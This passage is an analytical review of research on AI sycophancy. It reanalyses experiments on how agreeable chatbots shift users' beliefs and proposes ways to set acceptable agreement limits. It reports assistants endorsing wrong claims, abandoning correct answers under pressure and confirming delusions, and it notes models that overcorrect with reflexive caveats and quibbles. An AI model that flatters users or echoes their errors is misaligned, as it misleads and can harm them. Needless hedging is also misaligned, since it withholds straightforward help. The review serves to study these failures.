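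Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but "preserve" would fit the results better. Wrong beliefs survived with the high-sycophancy assistant but did not become detectably stronger, whereas the low-sycophancy assistant corrected some of them. The list of misconceptions made the low-sycophancy assistant better at spotting errors than an ordinary assistant would be, so the difference between the two assistants probably overstates what a developer could gain by removing sycophancy.

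The experiment shows that sycophancy can hurt novices, but it doesn't show whether it hurts them more than experts, because no experts took part. The students took a five-question quiz, but Bo and colleagues' analysis of belief accuracy used the scores only to adjust for differences in overall accuracy (*b*₂). It did not test whether sycophancy had more effect on the beliefs of students who knew less (*b*₃).

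A comparison with experts would also have to account for how often each group is wrong. Suppose novices are wrong about 50 of every 100 claims and experts about 10. An assistant that agrees with every claim would endorse five times as many errors from the novices. Experts would be misled less often even if each false "yes" influenced them just as much. A fairer test would compare how much confidence each group gains per wrong claim the assistant endorses.

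### How much people rely on the answer

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo. They are testing how far different levels of sycophancy shift people's opinions, how each level affects their decisions, and whether the best level depends on the user's confidence and reliance on AI. They separate numerical sycophancy, in which the assistant moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They do not seem to have published any results yet.

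Numerical sycophancy is a convenient dose because it has natural units. Suppose the true answer is 100 and a user guesses 140. An assistant that says 100 has a sycophancy *s* of 0, one that says 120 has 0.5, and one that says 140 has 1. If the user gives the assistant's answer a weight *w* and her own guess the remaining 1 − *w*, her final error is

40(1 − *w*(1 − *s*)).

This formula is not from the project, but it shows how reliance could act as a moderator:

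| | Error at *s* = 0 | Error at *s* = 0.5 | Error at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on the assistant (*w* = 0.8) | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Relies on it a little (*w* = 0.2) | 32 | 36 | 40 |

The heavy user is four times as sensitive to sycophancy because she gains more from an accurate assistant, but her answer is never worse than the light user's. This holds only if the assistant has the right answer, and the formula leaves out any false confidence that agreement gives her.

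### Kinds of decision

The thirty-decision experiment offers the widest comparison of topics. Conlon and Schwardmann sorted the decisions by six characteristics and found no significant difference on any of them, with either chatbot, in how a chat changed the gap between people with opposite leanings. In the table, negative numbers mean the gap narrowed compared with no chat. All figures are in standard deviations, and for the three decisions with only two options they use ratings of certainty instead of choices.

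| Kind of decision | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Effect of the extra sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.137 | −0.004 | 0.133 |
| Has a correct answer (7) | −0.181 | −0.037 | 0.144 |
| Moral (8) | −0.070 | +0.077 | 0.147 |
| Strategic (4) | −0.119 | −0.094 | 0.025 |
| Complex (15) | −0.146 | −0.036 | 0.110 |
| Financial (5) | −0.150 | −0.122 | 0.028 |
| Involves risk (7) | −0.086 | +0.049 | 0.135 |

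Conlon and Schwardmann ran their tests on the two middle columns, which show the effect at two levels of sycophancy. The last column, found by subtraction, shows how much the effect changed between those levels. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.070 on moral decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, compared with 0.159 on the rest. But the extra sycophancy had a similar effect on both, 0.147 on moral decisions and 0.128 on the rest.

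Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the line for moral decisions is higher but hardly steeper. If the chatbots slanted their arguments equally on both kinds of decision, the line would cross zero at a supporting share of about 69% for moral decisions, compared with 81% for others. The differences in height and slope are both uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference in slope runs from −0.15 to +0.19, so the slope could be twice as steep for moral decisions. Extra sycophancy seems to have had little effect on strategic and financial decisions, but those categories contain only four and five tasks, and chance could also explain why their slopes differ from the others.

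The task-by-task results don't show a dangerous topic either. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, ten of them at a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10). It widened the gap at that threshold in only one task, the price people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tests, chance alone would produce about three results that pass this threshold.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on politics and personal quarrels, in which sycophantic assistants left people with more extreme opinions or surer that they had been right. Much of the conflict comes from comparing the effect of having a chat at all with the effect of receiving more agreement. In all three settings, people who received more agreement ended up closer to their own side than people who received less. The thirty-decision experiment differs because an ordinary chat brought people's views closer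 together than no chat did. Cheng and colleagues could not have seen this in quarrels, because everyone in their experiments received a reply.

Topic may still matter, because a chatbot has few new facts that could bring people's views closer together on gun control or a private quarrel. None of the thirty decisions closely resembles either case. In the most political one, people rated an invented policy that would raise both incomes and prices, and that no party has adopted. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have a larger effect where people's identities are involved. A proper test would use the same assistants and the same measure of belief on every topic. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to personal or political conversations, but they varied the assistant's warmth, not its agreement.

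People also choose what to ask an assistant about, so the topics they bring to it matter most. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather chat about this task or a later one. They wanted to chat more often about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often about moral and strategic ones. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.20 standard deviations whether or not participants had wanted the chat.

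### Stakes

None of these chatbot experiments varied the stakes of a decision while keeping the decision the same. In the thirty-decision experiment, for example, everyone who estimated the tax bill could win the same $3. A few tasks were hypothetical, but they also differed from the paid ones in topic, such as coffee rather than tax, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of stakes.

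It is hard to guess whether higher stakes would strengthen or weaken the effect of an assistant's agreement on what users believe. Someone with a lot to lose might check the assistant's arguments more carefully, which would weaken the effect, or might be anxious for reassurance, which would strengthen it. A researcher could test this by offering some people $1 and others $30 for the same tax estimate, and giving each group both a baseline and a more sycophantic assistant. The researcher would need about 49,000 conversations, nearly five times as many as Conlon and Schwardmann collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as the average slope in the thirty-decision experiment. Even then, prize money is a poor substitute for the stakes of ending a marriage or refusing a medical treatment, which researchers can't assign at random.

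### Experience with AI

The clearest difference between people in the thirty-decision experiment was in how often they used AI. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap much more among the 1,029 people who used AI at least weekly than among the 481 who used it less (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that frequent users are, if anything, less susceptible to sycophancy. Adding the results for the more sycophantic chatbot changes the picture:

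| Group | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Effect of the extra sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at least weekly | −0.260 | −0.032 | 0.228 |
| Uses AI less often | −0.096 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| Uses AI for personal advice | −0.234 | −0.114 | 0.120 |
| Does not | −0.175 | +0.068 | 0.243 |
| Uses AI for work | −0.266 | −0.081 | 0.185 |
| Does not | −0.163 | +0.005 | 0.168 |

The ordinary chatbot increased convergence more for frequent users than for other people, but making it more sycophantic removed nearly all of that gain. The extra sycophancy had almost four times as large an effect on frequent users as on other people. That difference is just statistically significant, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

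This counts against Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred explanation, that infrequent users underestimate how slanted chatbots are and so fail to correct for it. In their model, this mistake raises the line by the same amount at every dose. Infrequent users should then have converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot too, but the two groups were almost identical there. The results look more like the earlier example of heavy and light reliance, where the lines start apart and meet. Frequent users may give a chatbot's answers more weight. They rated their conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than others did. They may also ask better questions, or differ in age, education or interest in the tasks, since nobody assigned them to use AI often.

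The other rows of the table are a reason for caution. People who use AI for personal advice were about half as sensitive to the extra sycophancy as people who do not, and using AI for work made almost no difference. Experience with AI therefore increases sensitivity, decreases it or barely changes it, depending on the measure. At least one of these patterns may well be due to chance.

Bo and colleagues also found that sycophancy harmed frequent users less. Their model implies that it lowered the accuracy score by about 22 points among students who used AI less and by about 4 points among those who used it more. But 15 of the 24 students used AI every day, so at most nine were in the low-use group. The model also had no term for the general difference between frequent and infrequent users. If frequent users did better with both assistants, the omission could make them look less sensitive to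 sycophancy than they were.

### Flattery and plain agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied an assistant's agreement and flattery separately in an experiment with 224 Americans, who talked to GPT-4o about self-driving cars for about six minutes. Sun and Wang chose this topic because opinions on it were evenly split. The assistant began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. The adaptive versions then gave only arguments that supported that opinion, while the consistent versions kept giving both sides. Half the versions of each kind praised the user warmly, and the other half were neutral and professional.

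Afterwards, people rated how authentic the assistant had seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Kept giving both sides | Adapted to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering manner | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting made the flattering assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. In written comments, 26 people who had the adaptive, flattering assistant expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral assistant agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points.

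The difference between the two manners is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but going by the published standard errors, neither the 0.48-point fall nor the 0.38-point rise would be significant on its own. The flattery was also hard to notice, as people rated the flattering versions only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones on a seven-point scale.

The evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang conclude that adapting lowered trust under a flattering manner and raised it under a neutral one, but they did not report a direct test of this. They estimated how much of any change in trust passed through authenticity, and found that this part was positive under a neutral manner and negative under a flattering one. For cognitive trust, which is how reliable and expert the assistant seems, the two differed by 0.16 points. Adapting also made people less irritated and less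 inclined to look for flaws, which raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points. The two figures come from separate models and can't simply be added, but it remains possible that agreement increased trust even when it came with flattery.

With 224 people, the experiment could detect only a large difference between the two manners in how adapting affected trust. Sun and Wang calculated that they needed at least 128 people to detect a "medium" interaction, which in a two-by-two design means a difference of a full standard deviation. For example, adapting might raise trust by half a standard deviation under one manner and lower it by half under the other. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 500 people.

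If the pattern is real, it affects how influence should change as agreement increases. The inverted U depends on people becoming suspicious as agreement increases, and flattery may cause that suspicion. An assistant that agreed in a plain, professional manner could then keep gaining influence at rates of agreement where a gushing one would start to lose it. Testing this would require at least three measured levels of agreement under each manner, and Sun and Wang had two.

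### People who already hold strong opinions

Sun and Wang also asked people to rate self-driving cars before and after the conversation. The average rating did not change significantly, but supporters' and opponents' ratings could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

Most people moved by a point or less on the seven-point scale, and those who started at 1 or 7 moved least. Sun and Wang attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. People with extreme opinions rarely softened them, but agreement could still have strengthened those opinions without changing the ratings, because someone who started at 7 had no higher rating to choose.

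Sun and Wang counted how many people kept or strengthened their opinion, leaving out those who started at neutral. The share was 73% with the adaptive, neutral assistant and 68% with the adaptive, flattering one, compared with 57% and 60% for the consistent versions. They did not report a significance test. With the neutral and flattering versions combined, the gap between adaptive and consistent assistants is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 12. The share also includes people whose opinion didn't move, so it mixes resistance to change with movement towards an extreme. Also asking participants how certain they were would help to separate the two.

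## How to set an acceptable rate of agreement

Developers have to choose how agreeable an assistant will be, even though nobody has established how users' beliefs change as agreement increases. Capping the agreement rate would be the simplest rule, although two assistants with the same rate can differ greatly in quality.

Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
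|---|---|---|
| Right claims endorsed | 70 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Wrong claims endorsed | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Mistakes | 5 | 45 |

Assistant B does slightly worse than an assistant that endorses 75 claims at random, which would endorse 22 or 23 of the wrong ones on average. A cap on agreement can also make a good assistant worse. If the developer of Assistant A had to bring its agreement rate down to 60%, the assistant would have to reject 40 claims. Only 30 are wrong, so it would contradict at least 10 users who were right.

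The rate also depends on who is asking. If users are right with probability *p*, and the assistant endorses a share *R* of right claims and a share *W* of wrong ones, its agreement rate is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

For Assistant A, *R* is 1 and *W* is 1/6. Its agreement rate would be 50% with users who are right 40% of the time and 92% with users who are right 90% of the time, although the assistant is the same.

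### Agreement with users who are wrong

*W* is a better target because it counts only the agreement that misleads people. *R* needs a target too, since an assistant that rejected everything would have a perfect *W* of zero.

An assistant is often unsure whether the user is right, so the developer also has to decide how sure it should be before it agrees. If wrongly endorsing a claim does harm *h* and wrongly rejecting one does harm *k*, endorsing does less harm on average when the probability that the user is right exceeds

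*h*/(*h* + *k*).

If wrongly agreeing that two medicines are safe to mix is nine times as harmful as wrongly disagreeing, the assistant should agree only when it is at least 90% sure they are safe. For a film's release date, where the two mistakes are about equally harmless, 50% is enough. This rule produces different agreement rates on different subjects without anyone choosing a rate. The assistant can also say that it is unsure, which is often better than either answer.

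A limit on *W* has to specify the test, because the result depends heavily on how much pressure the user applies. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the hard-sycophantic assistant built by Naveed and Fain abandoned a correct answer 9.7% of the time, which would meet a 10% limit. After repeated pressure, it ended up with a wrong answer 91% of the time.

### Changing only the user's view

*W* is undefined for questions without a right answer. For these, a developer can ask the same question twice, changing only the view the user expresses, and see how much the reply changes.

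Conlon and Schwardmann have the data for such a comparison, because their standard opening messages came in pairs that differed in the user's leaning. Their regression coefficients imply these chances that a chatbot's first reply would include a given argument:

| | User leans towards the higher option | User leans towards the lower option |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot, argument for the higher option | 32.5% | 22.0% |
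| Baseline chatbot, argument for the lower option | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| More sycophantic chatbot, argument for the higher option | 47.0% | 7.0% |
| More sycophantic chatbot, argument for the lower option | 9.9% | 36.1% |

If the user's leaning had no influence, the two figures in each row would be equal. On average, the baseline chatbot was 12 percentage points more likely to include an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 33 points more likely. The paper gives 23.4 and 66.2 points because it adds the shifts for the two kinds of argument instead of averaging them.

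The paired test avoids a weakness of the supporting share. Suppose there are ten good arguments about whether to save or spend a bonus, eight for saving and two for spending, and an assistant gives all ten to every user. If 90% of users lean towards saving, the average supporting share is 74%, which looks sycophantic. The paired test correctly gives zero, because the replies don't depend on the user's leaning.

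OpenAI (2025) applied the same logic to fairness in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. If a model gives Mike's proof 5 out of 5, it must give Maria's identical proof the same score. The example would test sycophancy if, instead of different names, the user wrote "I really like this" with one copy of the proof and "I really dislike this" with the other.

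Naveed and Fain ran a similar test on arguments, mathematical work and poems, comparing feedback with and without a remark about whether the user liked the work. Leaving out ties, a model that ignored the remark would give more positive feedback about half the time. When users said they really liked the work, feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons with the baseline assistant, 90.4% with the hard-sycophantic one and 65.2% with the objective one. When users said they disliked it, feedback became more positive in only 2.2%, 1.1% and 7.1% of comparisons. The objective assistant was much less affected by users' enthusiasm than the other two, but its feedback still usually became more negative when users disliked the work. A developer who tested only for excessive praise would miss this. These percentages don't measure how far the feedback shifted.

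When a user's opinion is evidence, as with the doctor who suspects pneumonia, the assistant's answer should shift as much as it would if an equally well-informed third party had given the same opinion.

### Borrowing a method from toxicology

These targets describe the assistant's behaviour. To set a limit, a developer also needs to know how much a given amount of agreement changes what people believe or do. Toxicologists face the same problem when they set limits on exposure to chemicals.

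Toxicologists long relied mainly on the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant harm. Small studies miss more harm, so under this method they make higher doses look safe. By that standard, Naveed and Fain's null result on opinion change would make even their hard-sycophantic assistant acceptable, although only 200 people took part.

The benchmark-dose method works differently:

1. Choose the largest effect that is tolerable, such as an injury in an extra 10% of animals.
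2. Fit a curve to the results at the tested doses.
3. Find the dose at which the curve reaches the tolerable effect, which is the benchmark dose.
4. Use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose as the limit.

A small study gives a wide interval and therefore a stricter limit, so a company that wants a looser limit has a reason to run a larger study.

The thirty-decision experiment provides enough figures for an illustration. The gap in choices narrowed by 0.216 standard deviations with the baseline chatbot (a supporting share of 61.9%) and by 0.033 with the more sycophantic one (77.3%). Suppose a developer wants to keep at least half of the baseline narrowing, or 0.108. On a straight line between the two results, the benchmark dose is

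61.9 + 15.4 × (0.216 − 0.108)/(0.216 − 0.033) = 71%.

For a cautious limit, the developer can draw the line through the least favourable end of each 95% interval. At those ends, the baseline chatbot narrows the gap by only 0.147 and the more sycophantic one widens it by 0.038. The same calculation for three possible standards gives:

| Standard | Benchmark dose | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep half of the baseline narrowing in choices | 71% | 65% |
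| Leave choices no further apart than without a chat | 80% | 74% |
| Leave confidence no further apart than without a chat | 68% | About 62% or lower |

The 74% figure is slightly below the 75% lower bound given earlier for the crossing because it combines the worst case for both chatbots. The limit for confidence is so low because the baseline chatbot's effect on confidence was small and uncertain (a narrowing of 0.05 standard deviations in the main text, p = 0.18).

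These limits illustrate the method and are not recommendations; Conlon and Schwardmann do not propose one. The limits come from two averages in conversations that lasted about three minutes. They apply to whole conversations, so a company that scored only first replies would need different numbers.

Toxicologists usually divide the result by safety factors, partly because people may be more sensitive than rats. Similarly, months of private use might affect people more than a short paid experiment does. For a supporting share of 71%, it makes more sense to shrink only the excess over an even balance of 50%. Halving that excess gives a limit of about 60%. Dividing the whole share by ten would give 7%, and an assistant held to that limit would argue against nearly everything.

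Choosing the standard is a value judgement. On a tax calculation, bringing people's answers closer together is useful because both groups move towards the correct figure. When people are deciding how much money to give a stranger, closer answers may only mean that one chatbot is nudging everyone towards the same amount. A developer could reasonably want the chatbot to keep bringing answers together on tax calculations, but ask only that it not drive people apart on decisions about giving.

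### How the shape of the curve changes the limit

The calculation assumed a straight line, but other curves pass through the same two averages. The table compares the line with two invented alternatives:

| Shape between and beyond the two chatbots | Keep half of the narrowing | No further apart than without a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 71% | 80% |
| Extra agreement has no effect up to 70%, then a steady one | 74% | 79% |
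| Extra agreement has a steady effect up to 67%, then none | 65% | No limit needed |

If agreement affects users' choices only above a threshold, the limit should be set just above or below that threshold, depending on how much effect is tolerable. Reducing agreement much further would annoy users without changing their choices. If the effect instead levels off at 67% agreement, a cut from 77% to 70% would achieve nothing, and a developer would have to go below 67% to make a difference. A small reduction could therefore be useless, even though it seems the safest policy when the shape of the curve is unknown.

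If the effect on users' choices rises in a straight line with agreement, no rate stands out as a limit, so the limit depends entirely on what the developer would give up by reducing agreement. A straight line is most plausible between about 62% and 77% agreement, because the slopes within each chatbot's conversations were similar. Most current models leaned towards the user less than the baseline chatbot did on the standard messages, so they probably fall at or below the bottom of that range, where nobody has measured the effect on choices.

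### Rare but severe harm

A limit based on the average shift in users' beliefs can miss the cases that worry people most. Suppose an assistant takes one user in 10,000 from 10% to 99% certainty in a delusion and affects nobody else. Average certainty rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which no survey would detect. But Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, and one in 10,000 of them is 100,000 people.

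For harm of this kind, a developer should limit the number of severe cases per million conversations. Testing such a limit directly takes a lot of data. If testers find no severe failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations with no severe failures.

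Concentrating tests on risky conversations makes it much easier to show that an assistant meets the limit. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user who expresses a delusion. The assistant would stay below one endorsement per 100,000 conversations overall if it endorsed the delusion in fewer than 1% of those risky conversations, and 300 tests without a failure would be enough to show that. The tests would have to resemble real conversations, including long ones, and the company would have to know how often users express delusions.

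Once a product is in use, a company can check its logs to see whether a change has helped. If severe cases occur in 0.076% of conversations, as they did in the Claude logs from December 2025, the company would need to rate about 62,000 conversations with each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change that cuts severe cases by half.

Some replies are bad enough to forbid. In one example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user says that television newscasters can read his thoughts. OpenAI classed a reply that this "makes perfect sense" as a violation. It approved a reply that acknowledged he had noticed a pattern, said that such patterns can be coincidences, and asked about times when the newscasters had said something unrelated to his thoughts. The approved reply did not bluntly contradict him, so a measure that counted only explicit disagreement might give it little credit.

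### What too little agreement costs

Users may like and trust an assistant less if it agrees with them less. In Naveed and Fain's study, people trusted the objective assistant less than the baseline one, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful and satisfying. If people stop using an assistant for these reasons, they won't benefit from its better answers. But the objective assistant's cooler manner may have caused part of the drop in trust, so a warmer assistant with the same standards might lose less.

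Users don't seem to like a chatbot more when it agrees with them more than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the baseline one and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be chance. A developer could therefore probably reduce agreement from the higher level to the baseline without losing users, but going below the baseline is riskier.

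In a second study, Naveed and Fain tested whether less agreement improves people's work. They had 198 people each draft two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revise them after feedback from one of the four assistants. People with the objective assistant added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. But the quality of the final emails, which a language model scored from 0 to 5, did not differ significantly. The objective assistant's effect was between −0.13 and +0.18 points compared with the baseline, so any benefit was small. The emails were short and easy, and blunt feedback may help more with harder work.

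Developers can also overcorrect. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now add caveats and small objections whether or not a claim deserves them. He wonders whether efforts to avoid sycophancy are to blame. This is one user's impression, but a company tracking only *W* would miss such a failure. It could detect the problem by also measuring the share of correct claims that an assistant endorses without inventing a quibble.

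### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version tells models not to say what they think people want to hear. Models may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

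OpenAI's new Model Spec criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that he might regret it, but he decides whether to send it. By this standard, a model can disagree with a user and still do as he asks, so a test should score what the model says separately from what it does.

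This principle doesn't set a permitted rate, and OpenAI's history shows the weakness of a principle when nobody measures whether models follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, as the company acknowledged in remarks quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if people eventually tire of flattery, but someone can remain satisfied for years with an assistant that confirms her mistakes.

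*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader set of OpenAI tests, which measure how well models follow its Model Spec on everything from conflicting instructions to style. A model could do well overall and still be sycophantic, so sycophancy needs its own pass mark. Constantin notes that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise tells the model to avoid sycophancy but specifies no rate. The company has published measurements, however, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% about relationships. These two subjects were exceptions, which is another reason not to rely on an overall average.

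Governments have mostly asked AI companies for processes to check their products. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", calling for safety tests and independent audits. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but does not mention sycophancy. Neither the letter nor the Act sets a permitted rate of agreement, though a regulator elsewhere may have.

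An auditor can report how often an assistant is sycophantic, but can't pass or fail it without a maximum acceptable rate. Anthropic's 25% sycophancy rate for relationship conversations might be harmless if most of the sycophantic replies were mild reassurance, or serious if they helped people decide to leave a partner. The company would have to find out what users believed and did afterwards to know which.
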